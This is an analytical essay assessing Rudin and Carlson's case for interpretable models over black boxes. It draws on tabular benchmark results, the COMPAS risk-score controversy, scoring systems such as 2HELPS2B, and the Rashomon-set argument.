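|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1203 | 1329 | 1352 |
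| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1178 | 1362 | 1404 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1355 | 1382 | 1394 |
| RealMLP (conventional neural network) | 1217 | 1401 | 1474 |
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 1866 | – | – |

The first four rows agree well with the tutorial. With default settings, 177 points separate the best conventional method from the worst. Tuning reduces the gap to 72, so the best beats the worst about 60% of the time. Tuning LightGBM gains more points than switching from untuned LightGBM to untuned CatBoost. Rudin and Carlson also wrote that boosted trees give good models without much tuning, which is true of CatBoost but less so of the other two. The last row doesn't fit the claim of a tie, because it leads the best boosted trees by 462 points and would win about 93% of the time.

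An Elo rating is based on how often a method wins, not by how much, so a method that is slightly better on every dataset gets the same rating as one that is far better on all of them. TabArena therefore also reports "improvability", the percentage by which a method's error would fall if the user switched to the best method for each dataset. It is 7.0% for TabPFN-3.5 and 16.4% for the tuned and combined LightGBM. LightGBM's figure is equivalent to reducing an error of 10% to about 8.4%, which would be valuable to a bank but perhaps irrelevant to a clinic with 200 patients.

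Improvability can mislead too, because it exaggerates small differences between models that make very little error. A model with an AUROC of 0.999 has half the error of one with 0.998, but hardly anyone would notice the difference. A version of TabFM, Google's foundation model, has a lower Elo rating than TabPFN-3.5 but a better improvability, at 5.8%. Prior Labs attributes most of its lead in improvability to two datasets on which the AUROC is already above 0.997.

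In *Beyond IID*, Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) built a harder benchmark, BeyondArena. They examined 1,128 datasets and kept 142, with up to a million training rows. Some are temporal, so the test cases come later than the training cases. Others are grouped, so the test cases come from a hospital, country or customer absent from the training data. The same difficulty arose when the Epic sepsis model was used at new hospitals. Purucker and colleagues compared three foundation models, used as supplied, with eight conventional models that they tuned.

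The foundation models were significantly better than everything else on half of the datasets, and at least one of them matched the best conventional model on another fifth. They clearly lost on 42 datasets, many of which were large, temporal or grouped, or had very many features. These properties often occur together. When Purucker and colleagues separated their effects statistically, only grouped data and having more than 100,000 training rows still put the foundation models at a disadvantage.

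TabPFN-3.5, released after that study, ranks first overall on BeyondArena, according to Prior Labs. Tuned conventional neural networks still lead on the grouped, temporal and large datasets, but TabPFN-3.5 matches them on the grouped and temporal ones when large datasets are excluded. On some of the grouped datasets, Prior Labs let its models see which group each row belonged to, which departs slightly from the benchmark's usual procedure.

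Companies with commercial interests are heavily involved in this research. Prior Labs sells TabPFN. Anyone may download the standard version for research and evaluation, but production use requires a paid license, and the most accurate version runs only through the company's service or in paid installations. Several *Beyond IID* authors work for Prior Labs, as do three of the four people who maintain TabArena. Another of the paper's authors, who helped create a rival foundation model, is affiliated with probabl, which develops data science software. The code and data are public, so outsiders can repeat the tests. The findings on large and grouped data deserve some extra trust because they are unfavorable to the product that several of the authors help sell.

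A benchmark from another company, Neuralk AI, had similar results. According to Mindful Modeler's *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*, recent foundation models won about 83% of the accuracy comparisons across the benchmark's 189 i.i.d. classification problems. Boosted trees did better on small tables with many categorical features and on yes-or-no questions with more than about 44,000 rows. Tuned neural networks did best on large problems with many or unequally sized classes. The benchmark didn't include logistic regression, so it can't show how often a much simpler model would have been good enough.

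### Interpretable models on tables

*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) compared interpretable methods with tuned boosted trees on 40 yes-or-no problems. The explainable boosting machine, an interpretable additive model with extra terms for selected pairs of features, had the highest average AUROC, 0.9188, against 0.9174 for LightGBM and 0.9168 for XGBoost. Its lead over LightGBM amounts to ranking 14 more pairs of cases correctly out of every 10,000.

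Krishnamoorthy created 16 of the 40 datasets artificially to test how methods handle combinations of features. On the 24 real datasets, LightGBM comes first at 0.9094, ahead of the additive model at 0.9080 and XGBoost at 0.9079. The three are practically tied with or without the artificial datasets, as Rudin and Carlson would predict. The comparison included no foundation models, so we can't tell from it whether an interpretable model would also perform as well as TabPFN.

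The artificial datasets show when to expect methods to perform differently. In one of them, the answer depended on two pairs of features among 100. The explainable boosting machine scored 0.956 and Krishnamoorthy's new method, designed to search for such pairs, scored 0.960, while XGBoost scored only 0.881. An analyst who suspects that two measurements matter only in combination has good reason to choose the method carefully.

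In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison, of 12 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. (They count 16 methods because they used four for both regression and classification.) On the 137 regression problems there was a clear order. The explainable boosting machine came first, followed by a group that included symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, and plain linear models were near the bottom. On the 79 classification problems there was hardly any order, apart from a small lead for the explainable boosting machine and poor results for naive Bayes, a simple method that treats the features as unrelated once the class is known.

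Billa and colleagues also tried to use a dataset's properties, such as its size and how far its classes overlap, to predict which of two methods would do better. This worked for regression but mostly failed for classification. This result supports the advice to try several methods, because an analyst with a yes-or-no question can't reliably know the winner beforehand. It also suggests that the tutorial's claim of a tie is safer for yes-or-no questions, the subject of both studies described above, than for predicting quantities. Billa and colleagues compared only interpretable methods, not black boxes.

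The recipe still works if the analyst also tries a foundation model on small and medium-sized tables. Trying one takes little effort and gives a good idea of how accurate predictions can be. If a simple model comes close to that accuracy, it is still the one to choose.

### What dated fastest

Rudin and Carlson name recurrent networks as the usual choice for language, but by 2019 transformers, which relate every word directly to every other, were already replacing them. The tutorial cites one transformer, the language model BERT, as an example of how much text such systems need. Transformers now underlie nearly all large language models, and TabPFN also contains one.

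Rudin and Carlson also thought systems that could generate any kind of realistic image or article were "still far off", though improving quickly. Less than four years later, the public had access to chatbots that could write a passable article on almost any subject.

Rudin and Carlson called deep learning "data hungry" and advised against large networks for small samples. They contrasted the 3.3 billion words used to pretrain a language model with early clinical trials, which rarely have even a hundred outcomes. But foundation models do particularly well on small tables, and BeyondArena includes some tables with only a few hundred rows. These networks still need enormous amounts of data, but developers can supply it beforehand, and for TabPFN they can generate it artificially. The tutorial's warning about gaps between training data and the real world has held up better, as the results on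 grouped data show.

The tutorial ends its discussion of limits with the statement that machine learning methods can do only what people train them to do, "which is to recognize and repeat patterns in data". By late 2026, AI systems had proved mathematical statements that had been open for decades. They had no earlier proofs of those statements to repeat, so "repeat" is too narrow a word. The systems may have combined familiar steps learned from many existing proofs, but mathematicians work that way too. If that counts as repeating patterns, the tutorial's statement no longer sets much of a limit.

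## The case for interpretable models and how it is put to non-specialists

### The argument

Rudin and Carlson generally advise choosing the simplest model when several perform equally well. For high-stakes decisions, they advise against black boxes unless one is absolutely necessary, which they doubt is ever the case.

Rudin and Carlson first argue that data are often flawed in ways nobody has noticed, like the X-rays with writing that indicated the type of equipment. A model trained on such data can do well in tests but fail in use. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google replaced the Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with a company's proprietary model, which rated the air as safe while people were reporting a layer of ash on their cars.

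How much interpretability matters depends on how much harm a mistake can do. Machine learning developed around tasks such as reading handwriting and placing advertisements, where mistakes do little lasting harm, but a wrong decision about bail or a loan can do a great deal. Rudin accepts black-box models where errors do little harm or where a person can correct the output. Her example in the AIhub interview is software that outlines organs in medical images.

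Rudin and Carlson then argue that people who know the subject can find a model's faults much more easily if they can follow how it makes predictions. Rudin's main evidence is her own work on New York City's power grid, where the records included free-text repair tickets and cable accounts from the 1890s. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) reports that the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed version of the data. The black box suggested repairs that made no sense. When Rudin switched to simple models, the engineers could criticize them and point out errors in the data, and the models became much more accurate than the black boxes had been.

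This is one project, described by the person who ran it. People can also find a model's faults without understanding how it works. Alexandra Chouldechova of Carnegie Mellon University pointed to studies of a health insurance algorithm and of commercial software that classifies faces by gender. In both, simple statistics on the results revealed unfairness.

Interpretability also helps people use a model alongside what they already know. A judge may know that a defendant has joined a drug treatment program, a fact missing from the database. To adjust the risk score sensibly, the judge needs to know how much age and criminal record contributed to it. COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts, doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

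### Why explanations may not help

When people distrust a black box, they often add a post-hoc explanation. Rudin objects that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that always matched the black box could replace it. If a simple model agrees with the black box on 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%. This problem is manageable, because an analyst can find those cases by running both models and comparing their answers.

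Two models can give the same answers for different reasons. Suppose a black box predicts rearrest from age and criminal record alone. Both are correlated with race in the American datasets Rudin has studied, so a simple model based on race could reproduce many of the predictions. If that model were used to explain the black box, a defendant might read that they were flagged because they are black, which would be false. Rudin proposes calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

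The usual way to explain a neural network's answer about an image is a saliency map, a heat map of the pixels that most influenced the answer. The tutorial shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the answer "Siberian husky" and one for a musical instrument, and they look almost the same. The maps show which pixels mattered but not how the network used them.

Rudin and Carlson accept that explanations are sometimes useful, such as when a map shows that a network relied on the wrong part of a picture. Their criticism therefore applies more strongly to using an explanation to justify a decision than to using one to look for faults.

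### COMPAS and data entry

Courts use COMPAS, developed by Northpointe (now equivant), in bail and parole decisions. It collects up to 137 answers, which people type in by hand. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of error, a full questionnaire has about a 75% chance of at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁷) and about a 40% chance of two or more. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) therefore overstated the problem in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* when they wrote that a 1% error rate could cause multiple wrong entries on almost every questionnaire.

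Most of the 137 answers don't affect the risk scores. Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, who represented the company, criticized the figure in a 2020 reply in the *Harvard Data Science Review*. Rudin, Wang and Coker agreed in their response, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), that the score for violent crime depends on at most 26 of the answers. If each answer has the assumed 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of an error that could affect that score is about 23%.

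The company, equivant, put the number of inputs even lower, at six, in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a 2018 article. It described most of the 137 as "needs factors", which help to assess what support a person needs. Six inputs would reduce the chance of an error to about 6%. But this count probably treats each subscale, such as history of violence, as one input. A subscale combines several answers, and a mistake in any of them could change the result.

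A man named Rodríguez was refused parole because his COMPAS score was miscalculated. Mistakes also happen with very simple scoring systems, as in a California case where someone entered too low a figure for a defendant's criminal history and the defendant murdered a bystander after being released. When the formula is public, a defendant or lawyer can catch such mistakes, but only if they check the calculation.

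COMPAS is better evidence against secrecy than against complexity. According to Rudin and colleagues, the company's 2020 reply described it as logistic regression on a small set of transformed features. If so, publishing the formula would make it a fairly ordinary statistical model instead of a black box. Jackson and Mendoza also wrote that agencies using COMPAS already have full access to its logic. The people it scores do not have that access, although the company was by then trying to make the model public under a patent.

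Rudin argues that courts don't need COMPAS, because a list of three rules using age, sex and number of past crimes predicts rearrest equally well. When the 2018 article reported that a two-question scale was about as accurate as COMPAS, equivant, the company behind COMPAS, took this as further confirmation that COMPAS predicts well. These conclusions are compatible, because COMPAS may predict well and still have no advantage over a free, public model.

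### ProPublica's inference about race

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants in Broward County, Florida. Part of its evidence was a regression that predicted COMPAS scores from features including age, criminal history and race. The weight on race was significantly different from zero, so ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after taking age and criminal history into account.

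Rudin and colleagues repeated ProPublica's regression and also found a large weight on race, but they reject the conclusion. ProPublica had divided age into three broad bands and treated everyone in a band as if they were the same age. If COMPAS scores fall steeply with age within a band, and one racial group in that band is younger on average, part of the effect of age will appear in the weight on race.

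To estimate the effect of age, Rudin and colleagues looked at the lowest scores at each age. These should belong to people with no earlier arrests and the least risky answers to everything else, which leaves only the contribution of age. The lowest scores form a curve, although they should form a straight line if age has a constant weight, as the company's manual says. For violent crime, the score falls by about 0.21 a year up to age 22, by 0.07 a year until about 35, and more slowly after that.

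They then subtracted this curve and tried to predict what was left, with and without race as a feature. With boosted trees, adding race reduced the error from 0.521 to 0.506 for the general score and from 0.452 to 0.443 for the violent one. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly after accounting for age and criminal history. The improvement is small, but it appeared with all four methods and for both scores, so the dependence may not be zero. They also had no data on the questions about work, education and drug use, which they expected to correlate with race.

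Rudin and colleagues also reconstructed the black box from outside, and they acknowledge that only the company could verify their account. Jackson and Mendoza replied that the formula in the manual was an informal description, which is compatible with the curve that Rudin and colleagues found. They also objected that the models "without age" still included age at first arrest. Rudin and colleagues answered that they had looked for an effect of that feature and found none.

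None of this refutes ProPublica's other main charge, which concerned unequal errors. *Reevaluating COMPAS* describes it as a violation of equalized odds, the requirement that a model make false alarms and miss true cases each at the same rate across groups. A model can fail this test without using race. Rudin and colleagues found that a model based only on age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition. In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica defended its work on accuracy, arguing that Northpointe had smoothed its accuracy curves in a way that hid differences between black and white defendants.

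Rudin and colleagues think the debate should have begun with transparency, since anyone could have settled the question about race by reading a published formula. Responding to their article in *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, Chouldechova agrees that transparency is important but argues that a simple public formula is not enough, because a risk score only informs a judge's decision and no formula exists for how the judge uses it.

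### Interpretability as a constraint on training

Rudin and Carlson treat interpretability as a condition that the model must meet during training:

minimize the average loss on the training data, subject to InterpretabilityPenalty(*f*) < C.

The penalty depends on the field. A scoring system uses the logistic loss, every weight must be a whole number from −10 to 10, and fewer than C weights can be nonzero.

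These conditions make the model easy to use but hard to find. Because the weights must be whole numbers, an algorithm can't reduce the error by adjusting them gradually. With 20 features, there are about 50 billion ways to give nonzero weights to exactly five of them. The RiskSLIM algorithm searches such possibilities by discarding whole groups that cannot contain the best answer.

RiskSLIM produced the 2HELPS2B score, which predicts seizures in intensive care patients from recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The algorithm chose both the factors and the points from a large collection of possibilities:

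| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 |
| Epileptiform discharges (spikes typical of epilepsy) | 1 |
| Any pattern faster than 2 Hz | 1 |
| One of three named patterns (LPD, LRDA or BIPD) | 1 |
| Patterns with superimposed fast or sharp activity | 1 |
| Prior seizure | 1 |

| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of seizure | under 5% | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

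A patient with brief rhythmic discharges, epileptiform discharges and a prior seizure has 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 points, or a 73.1% risk of seizure. The risks in the table fit the formula 1/(1 + exp(3 − total)), so each extra point multiplies the odds of a seizure by about 2.7. If a neurologist decides that the apparent rhythmic discharges were only interference from equipment, they can correct the total to 2 and the risk to 26.9% at the bedside, without a computer.

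For images, the constraint is in the structure of the network. The tutorial's bird-recognition network compares parts of a new photograph with parts of its training photographs and adds up the similarities to get a score for each species. It might label a bird a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat look like those of sparrows with that label, and it displays the matching parts. Skeptric's *Interpretable models with Cynthia Rudin* (2020), a blog post by a reader of the tutorial, objects that vision networks are still not robustly interpretable, because small deliberate changes to an image can fool them. The bird network is open to this criticism because a person can see which parts it matched but not how it calculated their similarity.

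The tutorial's other example is a neural network that Carlson helped develop for analyzing brain recordings. Its filters can respond only to the kinds of frequencies and spatial patterns that neuroscientists already use, so researchers can display what it has learned with their standard software.

### The objection from accuracy and the reply from noise

Requiring a model to be interpretable cannot improve the best possible fit to the training data, because it only narrows the set of models the algorithm can choose from. Many people conclude that interpretability must reduce accuracy.

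Rudin replies that models should not be compared by their fit to the training data, because with noisy data many different models predict new cases about equally well. The set of all such models of a given kind is called the Rashomon set, after the Japanese film *Rashomon*. If the set is large, it probably includes some simple models.

Noise makes the set larger, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a complex model is wrong on 6% of cases and a simple one on 10%. On a test set of 1,000 cases, the standard error of the simple model's rate is about one percentage point, so the four-point gap is clear. If chance reverses 30% of the outcomes, the error rates become 32.4% and 34%. The gap shrinks to 1.6 points and the standard error grows to 1.5, so the complex model is still slightly better, but the difference is hard to detect.

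Noise also makes a complex model more likely to overfit. Analysts respond by simplifying their models, and a larger share of simpler models are good, according to INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a report on Rudin's keynote that April. She told AIhub in August that she and her collaborators had proved several such results under "very general conditions".

The argument applies best to outcomes that nobody could predict perfectly, such as rearrest, illness or default on a loan. It is weaker for photographs, where the right answer is usually clear. Even with noisy outcomes, a large Rashomon set makes an accurate simple model likely but doesn't guarantee one, so the analyst still has to search for one and compare it with the best black box.

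An interpretable model can still be slightly less accurate than a black box, as one of Rudin's own cases shows. Her team studied a black box that predicted breast cancer years in advance from mammograms, and discovered that it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breasts. The much simpler model they built around that asymmetry performed "nearly as well", according to the INFORMS report. Losing a little accuracy may be worthwhile for a new warning sign that radiologists can check. The case also shows that studying a black box can help researchers build an interpretable model.

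The Rashomon set also provides a better way to judge which features matter. Rudin and Carlson note that two models can predict rearrest equally well even if one relies on age and criminal history and the other relies heavily on race. An analyst who looks at only one model may draw the wrong conclusion about how much race matters to the prediction. Rudin now wants algorithms to return all the good models instead of one, and her group has built an interactive tool that does this for decision trees. Users can look for a tree that also meets their fairness requirements or agrees with what they know about the subject.

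Large language models are outside the scope of these results. Rudin said in the August 2026 interview that "we currently have no idea how to make large language models interpretable", because nobody yet knows what interpretability means for them. The tutorial's approach needs a definition first, since it treats interpretability as a constraint for an algorithm to enforce.

### How Rudin and Carlson present the case

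The tutorial explains most of its mathematics under the first of its ten points. After that it relies mainly on real cases, such as the wildfires, COMPAS and the sparrow. This makes the argument easy to remember, but most of the cases are chosen to show black boxes failing and interpretable models succeeding, so they show that both happen but don't establish how often.

Rudin and Carlson are suspicious of companies that boast of "deep learning," and buyers can also use this suspicion as a simple test. It was a reasonable warning about hype in 2019, but the test would be unfair to a company that works with images, and neural networks now perform best on many tabular datasets too. A buyer would learn more by asking which simpler models the company tried and how well they did.

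Rudin and Carlson's claim weakens from "pretty much always" in the abstract to "generally" in the heading and "very often" in the body, which matters for readers who skim. In the body, they ask only that an interpretable model be "approximately as accurate" as the best black box. They also warn that such a model can be much more complicated to create, a warning missing from the abstract. In the closing summary, they describe interpretable models as "much easier to train" than neural networks, which is true of ordinary logistic regression but not of an optimized scoring system. A manager who read only the abstract and summary could therefore badly underestimate the work involved.

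The title of Rudin and Radin's 2019 essay, *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?*, presupposes that black boxes are unnecessary. The essay is built around a single story. Teams in the 2018 Explainable Machine Learning Challenge were supposed to build a black box from credit data supplied by the scoring company FICO, and then explain it. Rudin's team broke the rules by submitting a model that people could understand without a separate explanation.

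Skeptric called the essay "hyperbolic" and the tutorial "more nuanced", and approved of the tutorial's advice on choosing a model. The post's author had discovered Rudin's work through the essay, but was not convinced that interpretable models can almost always match black boxes. The post also noted that Rudin's team had received only an honorable mention in the challenge.

Skeptric's other complaint was that most of the research Rudin points to is her own. This is true of the tutorial's sixth point, that accurate interpretable models generally exist. The tutorial cites five studies of such models, and Rudin or Carlson co-wrote every one. That doesn't make the studies wrong, but researchers who favor a method may put less effort into tuning its competitors. The later benchmarks by Krishnamoorthy and by Billa and colleagues are more useful because they come from outside Rudin's lab.

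Rudin's April 2026 keynote at an INFORMS analytics conference used the power grid and the FICO challenge again, but its message was more positive than that of the tutorial, which is mostly a warning about the harm black boxes can do. In the keynote, Rudin argued that because many good models exist, people are free to choose one that suits its users. She also explained why simple models should do well in fields with uncertain outcomes, such as medicine, lending and criminal justice. According to INFORMS's summary, she concluded that nothing justifies choosing a black box by default in these fields when an interpretable model performs just as well. This conditional claim is easier to defend than "pretty much always", and an organization can test it on its own data.
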